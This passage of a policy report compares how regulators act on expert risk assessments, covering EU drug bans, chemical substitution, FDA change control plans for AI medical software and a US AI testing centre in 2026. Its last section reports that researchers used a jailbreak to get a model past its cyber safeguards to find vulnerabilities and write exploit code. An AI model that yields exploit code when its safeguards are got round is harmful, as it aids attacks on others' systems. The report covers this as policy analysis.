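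However, visible accidents do not always lead regulators to follow the Board's recommendations. The FAA refused the 2021 recommendations even though they followed a fatal collision that the Board had fully investigated. Plane & Pilot's *Soldotna, Alaska, Fatal Midair* reports that the Board again cited the lack of a requirement for traffic alerts after a 2020 collision at Soldotna killed seven people. The FAA still did not change its position. Road and rail accidents are also visible, yet at the end of 2025 the highway and railway regulators together had 100 open recommendations with unacceptable responses.

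The Board's procedure could also be used where there are no crashes. NIOSH could address each proposed limit to OSHA, then publish and classify OSHA's reply, and outside reviewers of AI developers could do the same with their recommendations. Replies would be harder to classify correctly when harm takes a long time to appear. If the Board wrongly accepts an alternative safeguard, another accident may reveal the mistake within a few years, but an assessor who accepted too weak a limit on a carcinogen might not find out for decades.

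## New drugs and substitute chemicals: products changed to escape a control

The NTSB's 2008 advice on traffic displays was still relevant to the airliner that crashed in 2025, because aircraft change slowly. Makers of drugs and industrial chemicals can replace a product much faster, sometimes by moving one small group of atoms elsewhere on the molecule.

Fast replacement creates two problems. First, a recommendation goes out of date when the products on sale change for unrelated reasons while officials are still deciding. Quicker decisions would help with this. Second, the control itself leads sellers to replace the banned product with a related one that the ban does not cover. Speed helps less with this problem, since sellers may just switch sooner.

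### How the EU bans a new drug

A new psychoactive substance is a drug that the United Nations drug conventions do not list. People can sell it legally until a country bans it, so traders advertised such drugs as "legal highs". They sold mephedrone, a stimulant, as "plant food".

The EU deals with these drugs in three stages. National experts report each new substance to an early warning system at the European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), called the European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction (EMCDDA) until 2024. If a substance causes concern, the agency writes an initial report, and the European Commission can then request a risk assessment from the agency's scientific committee. Finally, the Commission can add the substance to the EU's legal definition of a drug, which obliges member states to criminalise trafficking in it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents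 national governments, can block the addition.

Under the older rules, the Council made the decision. A 2017 reform gave that power to the Commission and shortened most of the deadlines. The table draws on the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2005/387/JHA* (2005), EMCDDA's *New legislation published today to bring faster response to new drugs* (2017) and the agency's current regulation, as reproduced on EUR-Lex.

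| Stage | 2005 rules | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| First report on the substance | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Request for a risk assessment | 4 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Risk assessment | 12 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Commission's proposal (2005) or decision (current) | 6 weeks | No fixed limit |
| Council's decision (2005) or objections from Parliament and Council (current) | No fixed limit | 2 months |
| National laws | 12 months | 6 months |

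The EU has usually banned substances after assessing their risks. It controlled six of the nine substances assessed between 1997 and 2004, according to EMCDDA's *Monitoring new drugs*, and both of those assessed between 2005 and mid-2011. The total is eight of 11 (73%). The EU did not necessarily reject advice on the other three, ketamine, GHB and MBDB, because an assessment may not support a ban, and doctors use ketamine as an anaesthetic.

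### How long three bans took

The Council banned mephedrone on 2 December 2010, 12 months after the EU agencies began their first report on it. Member states then had up to a year to change their laws, so the whole process could take two years. In a survey for the European Commission's *Assessment of the functioning of Council Decision 2005/387/JHA* (2011), most member states called the procedure too slow, and 17 favoured an emergency version. One state warned that a temporary ban might stay in place even if the assessors later found no evidence of harm.

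Isotonitazene, one of a group of very potent synthetic opioids called nitazenes, was on the EU market by April 2019. The scientific committee assessed it on 26 May 2020, and the Commission banned it 14 weeks later, in *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2020/1687* (2020). Member states had until 3 June 2021 to apply the ban, about 26 months after the drug's first known appearance.

The assessors had little evidence on isotonitazene. They knew of 24 seizures and two deaths in Europe, and 21 deaths in North America. Laboratories did not routinely test for it, so they had probably missed cases. More people would have died before better evidence became available. The assessors relied partly on the drug's close resemblance to two opioids that the UN conventions already controlled.

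In a more recent case, most of the time passed after the risk assessment. On 28 February 2025 EUDA began collecting information for its initial report on 2-MMC, a stimulant related to mephedrone. It delivered the risk assessment on 27 May, less than three months later. The Commission adopted a ban on 2-MMC and two other stimulants on 14 October, in *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025). The ban entered into force on 12 January 2026, after a two-month period for objections, and member states had until 12 July to apply it, according to EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs* (2026).

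The process took about 16 and a half months, compared with up to 24 for mephedrone. The assessors used less than a fifth of that time, so speeding up their work further would save little. But the count starts only when the agency decides that a substance deserves a report. 2-MMC was on the European market by 2013 (EUDA, 2025), and Sweden found it in a customs seizure in 2014. Starting the procedure then might have wasted effort, because the drug nearly disappeared a few years later.

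### How many new drugs appear

Member states reported 10 to 15 new substances a year between 2005 and 2008, 41 in 2010 and 66 in 2016. In 2025 the number was 50, about one a week, which brought the total that the agency monitors to 1,050, according to EUDA (2026). These counts depend partly on how hard countries look for new substances. In 2010 the United Kingdom reported a third of them, which the Commission attributed to the country's strong detection work.

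The three stimulants banned in 2025 brought the EU's own list of new drugs to 24 entries. Comparing 24 with 1,050 exaggerates the gap, because national laws and the UN conventions cover many of the other substances, and some never spread widely enough to need an EU ban.

Even in a market with hundreds of products, a few can account for most of the supply. In early 2025, EUDA was monitoring 178 synthetic cathinones, which are stimulants related to the active ingredient of the khat plant. According to preliminary figures, police and customs reported more than 43 tonnes of cathinones in 2024. Three substances, which the EU then banned, made up over 40 tonnes of that. Banning individual substances can therefore cover most of a market, at least until sellers change products.

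### Mephedrone and its replacements

Mephedrone's chemical name is 4-methylmethcathinone, or 4-MMC. The drugs 3-MMC and 2-MMC contain the same atoms, but one small group is attached at a different point on the molecule's ring. Chemists call such substances positional isomers.

When European countries controlled mephedrone, 3-MMC appeared, apparently as a legal alternative, according to the EUDA's *Precursor assessment report of 2-bromo-3′-methylpropiophenone* (2026). The Netherlands banned 3-MMC in October 2021, and the Commission added it to the EU list in March 2022. Police and customs across Europe reported nine cases of 2-MMC powder, totalling 39 grams, from 2018 to 2021, and 1,902 cases, totalling 45.7 tonnes, from 2022 to 2024. Much of the 2-MMC that users brought to drug-checking services had been sold to them as 3-MMC, so many did not know they had changed drugs.

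The timing suggests that the bans on 3-MMC shifted the market towards 2-MMC, but the bans do not explain why the market grew. Reported quantities of all cathinones had already risen from 0.7 tonnes in 2020 to 8.5 tonnes in 2021, as European suppliers imported more from chemical companies in India. These figures include legal imports and may count a shipment twice if police later seized it.

EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* describes a "reactive replacement strategy", in which producers switch to newer drugs and newer raw materials to avoid controls. After countries agreed to control HHC, a semi-synthetic relative of the active ingredient in cannabis, other semi-synthetic cannabinoids became widely available. Researchers have hardly studied their effects in people. A ban can therefore move users from a drug with known risks to one with unknown risks, which may be higher or lower.

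Bans can still reduce supply for years if they apply in the country where the drug is made. Chinese companies originally supplied 2-MMC, and it became scarce in Europe after China banned it in October 2015. It returned only when importers found suppliers in India, which apparently does not control the drug.

### Banning a whole class

Member states told the Commission in 2011 that banning one substance at a time encouraged producers to switch to a substitute. Some states already controlled whole classes of substances through generic definitions. A law of this kind describes a core molecule and the ways a chemist might alter it, and bans every substance that fits the description, including those nobody has made yet.

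By 2025, nine member states controlled 2-MMC through a generic definition of cathinones. Austria, Greece and Malta controlled it because their laws treated it as an isomer of mephedrone. None of these 12 countries needed a new ban when 2-MMC returned. Six member states had no control on it, including the Netherlands. The Netherlands reported imports from India amounting to 97% of the 2-MMC powder found in Europe since 2013. Importers may have chosen the country because the drug was legal there, though its large ports and established drug trade would attract them anyway. The Dutch government introduced a generic definition on 1 July 2025.

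A generic definition removes the sellers' legal excuse and the need for officials to start again with each variant, but it does not by itself remove a drug from the market. Police still found 2-MMC in Germany, Italy and Poland, which all had generic definitions.

The scientific objection is that substances in the same class can differ widely in their effects. The Commission argued in 2011 that assessing many substances together was difficult in practice and less robust than assessing them separately. EU law now allows the drugs agency to write a combined assessment of similar substances, but the assessment has to identify the characteristics of each one. This can save time on existing substances, but it does not cover variants that appear later.

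### When sellers leave the class

On 1 May 2019, China applied a class-wide control to a much more dangerous group of drugs, banning all substances related to fentanyl, a potent opioid, after years of listing them individually. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States then fell sharply. But Mexican criminal groups made fentanyl from Chinese raw materials, so the supply continued by a different route.

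In Europe, newer opioids came from other chemical families. All seven opioids first reported there in 2024 were nitazenes, according to The Brussels Times' *'More potent than fentanyl'*. Isotonitazene was already on the EU market in April 2019, before the Chinese ban took effect, so sellers may have anticipated the ban or turned to nitazenes for other reasons. The EU's ban on isotonitazene alone did not stop other nitazenes from appearing.

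China banned nitazenes as a class in July 2025. Orphines, another family of synthetic opioids, are among the newest threats. Euronews (2026) reports that nine have appeared in Europe and been linked to more than 30 deaths, and that two, cychlorphine and spirochlorphine, have reached a dozen or more countries. EUDA published initial reports on both in 2026. Orphines had been spreading since 2024, so China's ban cannot have started the trend, though it may have accelerated it.

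Class-wide bans therefore seem to work better against close relatives of a banned drug than against substances from a different chemical family. They may also make the market less predictable, because sellers who can no longer avoid a ban by slightly changing a familiar drug have a reason to try a less familiar one.

### The United Kingdom's near-total ban

British ministers normally have to consult an expert body, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, before they control a drug under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, but they do not have to follow its advice. In 2023 the council advised against controlling nitrous oxide under the Act, and the government controlled it anyway. Since 2011 ministers have also been able to ban a new drug for up to a year while the council studies it.

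Parliament went further in the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016. The Act bans the production, supply and import of any substance that can produce a psychoactive effect, with exemptions that include alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines. Possession for personal use is an offence only in prisons and similar institutions. Selling a new psychoactive drug is therefore illegal from the day a chemist invents it, and no assessor has to show first that it is harmful.

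The Home Office, the ministry responsible, reviewed the Act in 2018 and found that shops had largely stopped selling new psychoactive substances openly and that fewer people in the general population were using them. But some of the trade had moved to street dealers, and synthetic cannabinoids remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The review mostly compared conditions before and after the Act, so it could not separate the Act's effect from other changes in drug use.

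Closing shops in one country can also move them to another. When Polish authorities acted against more than 1,300 shops selling legal highs, traders opened similar ones in the neighbouring Czech Republic, according to the Commission's 2011 assessment. The British ban covers online sellers in the UK and imports from abroad, but police and customs still have to find the packages.

The UK still needed narrower controls after the 2016 Act. In January 2025 it added a generic definition of nitazenes to the 1971 Act, which carries heavier penalties than the 2016 Act and makes possession a crime.

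### Costs to research and medicine

A broad ban can cover substances that would have been useful. To limit this problem, the EU excludes drugs with an approved medical use from its risk assessments. But this exclusion also meant that the agencies never assessed mCPP, which manufacturers use to make medicines, and it continued to turn up in ecstasy tablets.

Banning 2-MMC does little harm to science, because its only known legitimate uses are in research and as a reference sample for laboratories. The harm done by a generic definition is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what the untested members of the class might do. Researchers in the United States objected when the government temporarily banned all relatives of fentanyl in 2018, because they needed the strictest type of federal registration to study any of them. Congress made the ban permanent in 2025 but simplified registration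 for some research. The British Act exempts approved scientific research. These provisions suggest that lawmakers can control a whole class while limiting the harm to research, although a company may still be reluctant to develop a medicine from a banned class.

### When industry replaces one harmful chemical with another

Industrial chemicals change more slowly than drugs, and most companies that replace one are trying to obey the law. The result can be similar. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks*, give several examples of what specialists call regrettable substitution, in which the replacement also turns out to be harmful:

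| Original chemical | Replacement that raised concerns |
|---|---|
| Bisphenol A (BPA), used in plastics | Bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F (BPF) |
| PFOS and PFOA, two PFAS | Other PFAS, including PFHxS and GenX |
| Brominated flame retardants | Organophosphate flame retardants |
| Methylene chloride | 1-bromopropane |
| Trichloroethylene (TCE) | n-hexane |

The last two rows involve solvents that the US EPA has tried to ban. A ban on TCE protects workers only to the extent that its replacement is safer as they use it.

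An assessment of one chemical usually has no direct legal effect on similar chemicals. If a restriction covers only BPA and not the wider group of bisphenols, officials need a separate proposal with evidence about BPS to restrict BPS. Chemical similarity is a good reason to suspect a hazard, but small changes to a molecule can greatly alter its effects, so a manufacturer can reasonably object to a ban based only on tests of a different chemical.

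Under the EU's REACH regulation, companies have to supply more safety data as the quantity of a chemical increases. They do not have to register a chemical below one tonne a year, and between one and ten tonnes, they may not have tested it for long-term toxicity or harm to a developing fetus. A new replacement usually starts at a low volume, so regulators know least about it when companies are deciding whether to adopt it. Pressure on BPA led to large increases in the use of BPS and BPF before scientists had comparable evidence about them.

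A replacement chemical can stay in use for decades. The EU first restricted PFOS in 2006 but received a proposal to restrict PFAS, the group that includes PFOS, only about 17 years later. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty that restricts long-lasting pollutants worldwide, restricted PFOA ten years after PFOS. For industrial chemicals, the main problem is therefore that controls push companies towards related chemicals that regulators are slow to examine, and outdated advice is a lesser problem.

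### Can regulators prevent harmful substitutes?

Dosunmu and colleagues studied this question under REACH and the Stockholm Convention. They analysed laws, policies and guidance, and interviewed 31 people between November 2024 and March 2025. Nine interviewees worked in industry, seven in government, six in consultancies, five in universities and only two in campaign groups. The researchers developed recommendations from recurring themes, and present the recommendations as their own interpretation, not as a consensus among interviewees.

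Their most ambitious proposal is to screen chemicals before companies can register them. Regulators would sort each chemical into green, amber or red according to its likely hazards. Amber and red chemicals would receive only temporary registration, perhaps for two to five years, with conditions to limit exposure while scientists studied them further. Suspicious replacements would then get limited access by default, instead of unlimited access. Screening would also give more work to regulators, who already lack staff and expertise, according to the study. Computer models could do some of the early screening, but they cannot yet reliably predict effects such as cancer or long-term toxicity.

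A narrower proposal is to require more data on any replacement for a chemical of very high concern, whatever the replacement's volume. This would directly address the lack of evidence on new replacements, but regulators would have to know which chemicals were replacements, and the descriptions in REACH registrations are often too general to show this. Dosunmu and colleagues therefore also recommend that companies report how well a chemical has to perform in each use and provide basic information on chemicals in volumes below one tonne.

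The researchers also support assessing and restricting chemicals in groups. The proposed EU restriction on PFAS would cover the whole family, with transition periods of five to twelve years for some uses and exemptions for others. As with generic definitions of drugs, the group may include less harmful members, and Dosunmu and colleagues want regulators to release those if the evidence supports it.

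Group restrictions are harder to apply to industrial chemicals than to recreational drugs, because industry needs a substitute that does the same job. If regulators restrict a whole family at once, companies may have little time to test an alternative from outside it. Dosunmu and colleagues cite the rapid replacement of PFOS and PFOA as an example of this time pressure. A longer transition gives companies time to find a safer product, but also prolongs exposure to the old one.

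Companies often start replacing a chemical before it is banned. In a survey by ECHA, nearly a fifth of companies said they had replaced a chemical only after a restriction took effect. Others acted when the EU put the chemical on an official list of concern, or in response to customers. Regulators who wait for the final ban before examining alternatives may therefore be too late. The researchers recommend publishing information about known alternatives earlier. They also want regulators to check regularly on companies permitted to keep using a dangerous chemical, because the two sides now generally have no contact about substitution until the company applies to renew its permission.

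Interviews can show where a procedure fails, but not how many harmful substitutions a new one would prevent. Dosunmu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a systematic evaluation of early screening. They also favour making registrations expire, so that companies would have to update their evidence, as pesticide makers generally do every 7 to 15 years. The planned revision of REACH, which the Commission abandoned in April 2026, included a ten-year limit on registrations.

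## Medical software: approving future changes in advance

Unlike sellers of recreational drugs, who change their products to escape controls, makers of medical software mostly change theirs to improve them, and controls can hinder those improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both assesses the risks of a medical device and decides whether a company may sell it. A company generally has to apply again before it sells a significantly changed version. Such a version therefore stays off the market by default, whereas an industrial chemical usually stays in use. Since 2022, the law has allowed a company to ask FDA to approve a set of future changes in advance.

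### Why updates are a problem

Many newer devices use machine learning, in which a company trains the software on data, such as thousands of labelled X-rays, instead of writing every rule by hand. FDA's list of AI-enabled devices has 1,614 entries, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Most reach the market through the "510(k)" procedure, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that FDA took a median of 151 days to clear AI devices this way in 2024. A company that retrained its software every three months would finish the next version before FDA cleared the previous one.

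Leaving the software unchanged is also risky, because a fixed model gradually becomes less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners, treat different patients and change their practices. European manufacturers often sell fixed models anyway because reassessment is expensive, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*.

*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (2025) uses the term "the update problem" for the question of whether a regulator should authorise only the version it reviewed or an algorithm that can go on learning. In 2019 FDA proposed a compromise in which a company would describe in advance how its software would change and within what limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, Congress gave this idea a legal basis in a law of 29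 December 2022. Under that law, a company needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a "predetermined change control plan" that FDA has already approved.

### What a plan contains

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the company expects to make it, and whether the software will change automatically. FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the company can test.
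2. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. The protocol sets acceptance criteria in advance. If an update fails them, the company should record the failure and drop the change, unless the cause turns out to have nothing to do with the plan.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

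FDA reissued the guidance in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance's recommendations are not binding, but companies must follow a plan once FDA has authorised it. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated" and "misbranded" legally, so FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

Under the U.S. Code (2022), a company that wants to show equivalence to an existing device must also compare its own with the version that FDA reviewed, not a version changed later under a plan. Otherwise, a competitor could rely on changes that FDA had never examined individually. Once FDA clears the changed version in a later application, other companies can use it for comparison.

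### One update inside a plan and one outside it

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the company to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real episodes it detects) stays within a set margin of the original. FDA leaves the numbers blank, so those given here are invented.

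Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 3 percentage points, so the company must show that sensitivity is still above 87%. In a test on 1,000 episodes, the retrained software detects 895, or 89.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87.6% to 91.4%. Because the whole interval is above 87% and false alarms have fallen significantly, the company can release the update without a new application. If it had tested only 200 episodes and detected 179, the sensitivity would still be 89.5%, but the interval would extend down to about 85% and the update would not meet the requirement.

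Comparing each update with the original prevents a gradual decline. Suppose three successive updates each reduce sensitivity by 2 points. Each is within 3 points of the version before it, but after the second, sensitivity is 86%, which is 4 points below the original and below the limit. FDA recommends testing each update against both the original and the latest version.

Suppose the company discovers that its retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The company has to submit a new application, even if the software still does its old job just as well, because the plan includes no method for testing predictions.

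A company can also break a plan while making a change the plan lists. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains its ventilator software as planned but tests it against a different reference standard (the answers that count as correct) from the one in the plan. This company also has to apply again.

At least one company has updated a device under a plan. The device, Fibresolve, is software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on data from patients whose records the company had not used in training. The company also had to check that the update was no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

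### How many devices have plans

Few companies use predetermined change control plans, though researchers disagree about how few. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA's databases in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Eglovitch (2026) summarises their results in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Almarie and colleagues read FDA's summaries of the devices it authorised in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* covers radiology devices, which make up more than three quarters of the entries on FDA's list.

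| Study | AI devices examined | With a plan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 794, authorised 2023–2025 | 43 | 5.4% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, authorised in 2024 | 28 | 16.7% |
| *Evaluating Transparency* | 870 in radiology, authorised by April 2026 | 34 | 3.9% |

These counts are inconsistent. The radiology study found 22 devices with plans in 2025. Adding the 28 that Almarie and colleagues found in 2024 gives 50, more than Dabek and colleagues found in three years. FDA's records may partly explain this, since its database and summaries did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology devices. The radiology percentage is also low because most of those devices predate such plans. Even on the highest count, five out of six new AI devices had no plan.

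Dabek and colleagues found that companies with different levels of experience had obtained plans, but could not identify what was holding companies back. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes that the company can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* objects to a similar scheme proposed for the EU because developers of innovative AI often cannot predict what they will want to change.

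### What is known about the quality of plans

Of the 43 plans that Dabek and colleagues studied, 90% publicly reported a list of modifications, 83% a protocol and 72% an impact assessment. In the radiology study, public descriptions scored an average of 5 on a scale of 0 to 8 against FDA's guidance. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or how large a decline in performance would trigger retraining.

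These studies cover only what FDA and companies publish. The full plans may be more complete, because FDA asks companies to include monitoring arrangements and retraining triggers in the protocol and lets them withhold trade secrets from the public version. But a hospital choosing between devices can see only the public version.

The guidance is also incomplete for newer software. Some developers now use one language model to judge the output of another and select the better update. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), FDA has not said what evidence would justify an update chosen this way. The paper recommends an independent clinical evaluation of each such update.

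### Recalls and performance after updates

In a recall, a company removes or corrects a device that breaks FDA's rules. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined the causes of 162 recalls of AI devices. The recorded cause was software design in 68 recalls and a software change, or poor control of such changes, in only seven. The cause of another 37 was still under investigation.

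Two other studies suggest that the original version is often the problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

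These figures do not show that updates are safe. Nobody has published the number of updates, so the seven recalls cannot be expressed as a share of all updates, and companies may rarely have updated their devices. The recall data also end in 2024, when most plans were new or did not yet exist, and none of the three studies separates devices with plans from those without. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. According to *AEGIS*, a slow loss of accuracy may never appear in FDA's adverse event database, because companies do not have to report it.

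### How often FDA departs from its advisers' votes

FDA's drug decisions provide a better record of advice accepted and refused. Before some decisions, FDA asks a committee of outside experts and some patient, consumer and industry representatives to take a non-binding vote on a question. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, reviewed 409 meetings held from 2010 to 2021. FDA had followed 262 (88%) of the 298 votes they could compare with its actions as of November 2022.

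| Question | Votes compared | FDA acted as advised | FDA was more permissive | FDA was stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a new drug | 207 | 182 | 20 | 5 |
| Approve a new use of a drug | 57 | 51 | 3 | 3 |
| Take a safety measure | 26 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Withdraw an early approval | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 298 | 262 | 26 | 10 |

FDA was therefore more permissive than its advisers in 26 of the 36 disagreements. However, which side looks more cautious depends on the cut-off date. One year after the votes on new drugs, FDA had approved eight that the committees opposed and had not approved 22 that they supported, so it looked more cautious than its advisers.

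Some approvals that came long after a negative vote may reflect new evidence. Among approved drugs, the median time from vote to approval was 700 days after a negative vote and 74 days after a positive one. But committees had advised FDA to wait for trial results on two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, and FDA approved both before those results were available.

Only eight of the 325 FDA advisory committee meetings with a regulatory vote revisited an earlier question, and in six of those the committee changed its vote from no to yes. If FDA had gone back to its advisers more often, some of the apparent disagreements might have disappeared.

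Other studies found broadly similar rates. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that FDA's actions matched 75 of 88 recommendations (85%). Earlier research cited by Daval and colleagues found 78% agreement for 2008 to 2015, and 72% for new drugs between 1997 and 2006.

All these rates leave out decisions for which FDA did not seek a vote, which have become more common. The number of committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. According to another study that Daval and colleagues cite, committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 but only 6% in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets the failure to reconvene committees as a way to protect FDA's reputation. The data do not establish a motive, and Daval and colleagues suggest that the decline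 may also be due to the cost of meetings and greater reliance on internal reviews.

### Does a single agency remove the gap?

In 2024, FDA took a median of 162 days to authorise an AI device, counting devices that did not use the 510(k) procedure. OSHA, which often relies on another agency's research, took an average of 93 months to issue a workplace standard. The difference is better explained by what happens before the agency decides. A device company cannot sell its product until FDA authorises it, so it has a strong reason to supply the evidence and press for an answer. FDA also does both the assessment and the decision, but this cannot explain most of the difference, because EPA does both too and took ten years to get from its finding on TCE to a ban.

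The votes on drug safety measures are a fairer test because those drugs were already on sale and, like TCE, would stay on sale if FDA did nothing. FDA followed the advice in 23 of 26 cases, but it had chosen which questions to ask, and in all three disagreements it declined a control that its advisers wanted.

A single agency can also make disagreements harder to see. If FDA's reviewers find a change control plan deficient, the company can withdraw it and still get the device authorised. Outsiders then cannot tell that the company ever proposed a plan. The 43 plans that Dabek and colleagues found are therefore only the successful ones, and nobody outside FDA can calculate how many it turned down.

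Once FDA has authorised a plan, the company tests each update and decides whether it passes, much as AI companies decide whether their own models are ready for release. The company keeps the test records, and FDA does not intend to reassess whether those updates were adequate when the company next applies. Inspectors could check the records, but none of these studies measures how often companies break their plans.

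The radiology study recommends that FDA authorise a plan only if the company publishes standardised information about it, including how the company will monitor performance. This would help outsiders check updates. To measure how far FDA's decisions depart from its reviewers' recommendations, outsiders would also need FDA to publish the plans that companies withdrew and the reviewers' objections to them.

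## The United States government's AI testing centre and the decisions of 2026

A company needs FDA authorisation to sell a medical device in the United States, but it can normally release an AI model without permission from any federal agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests the most advanced models. It is a risk assessor with no power over releases. In June 2026 other parts of the government restricted new models from two companies, and CAISI appears to have had little influence on either decision.

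### What the centre does

The Biden administration created the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and presented the change as a move away from regulation, but the centre's work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre tests whether models could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

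Developers take part voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the centre since 2024. In May 2026 both companies renegotiated their agreements, and Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI signed new ones. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

Those 40 assessments cannot be used as the denominator of an adoption rate, because an assessment does not have to recommend anything. For example, in its summary of tests on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, CAISI (2026) rated the model's abilities and safeguards but proposed no controls.

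Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. No statute establishes it, so an administration can easily change its role. The centre receives $10 million a year from Congress, and in 2026 it also had about $5 million from a federal loan. Its British counterpart has about eight times the centre's regular budget, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

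### A dismissal, an executive order and a halt to reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became the centre's director. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic shares to take the job. The White House forced him out after four days. The Washington Post reported that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. None of the published accounts links his dismissal to anything the centre had found. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him.

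On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security. It directed agencies to set up a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to Fortune (2026). The administration also had until August to create a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The order gave prominent roles to the Treasury Secretary and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

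That complaint comes from unnamed people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. They also said the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. They said the White House had already told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans.

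Some secrecy is defensible, because a detailed report on how well a model attacks computer networks could help attackers choose which model to use. But publishing was the centre's main way to influence companies that could ignore it. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross on 26 June about the halt, and his office said he wanted the centre to resume publishing.

The centre published again in July, at least on Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 summary appeared on 17 July, 31 days after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after that Chinese model's release and before the date by which its developer planned to let anyone download it. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

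Slow assessment was therefore not the obstacle here, although it had been for many American chemicals. In August Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, complained more narrowly that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In November the Associated Press still reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The halt may have applied mainly to American models, which would fit all these accounts.

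### The ban on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations. They share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks. Three days later the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

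The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later tested older and weaker models, including one from OpenAI. Many could find the same vulnerabilities, and all could write the same code.

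The centre's findings are known only from what others have reported. Anthropic says that the centre's researchers tested both the original safeguards and a later, improved version, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company had an interest in reporting this, and it does not say when the tests took place. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown. If the centre had reached its favourable view before the shutdown, the government restricted Fable despite its own assessor's findings; if not, the government acted without waiting for them. Nothing public suggests that the centre recommended the ban.

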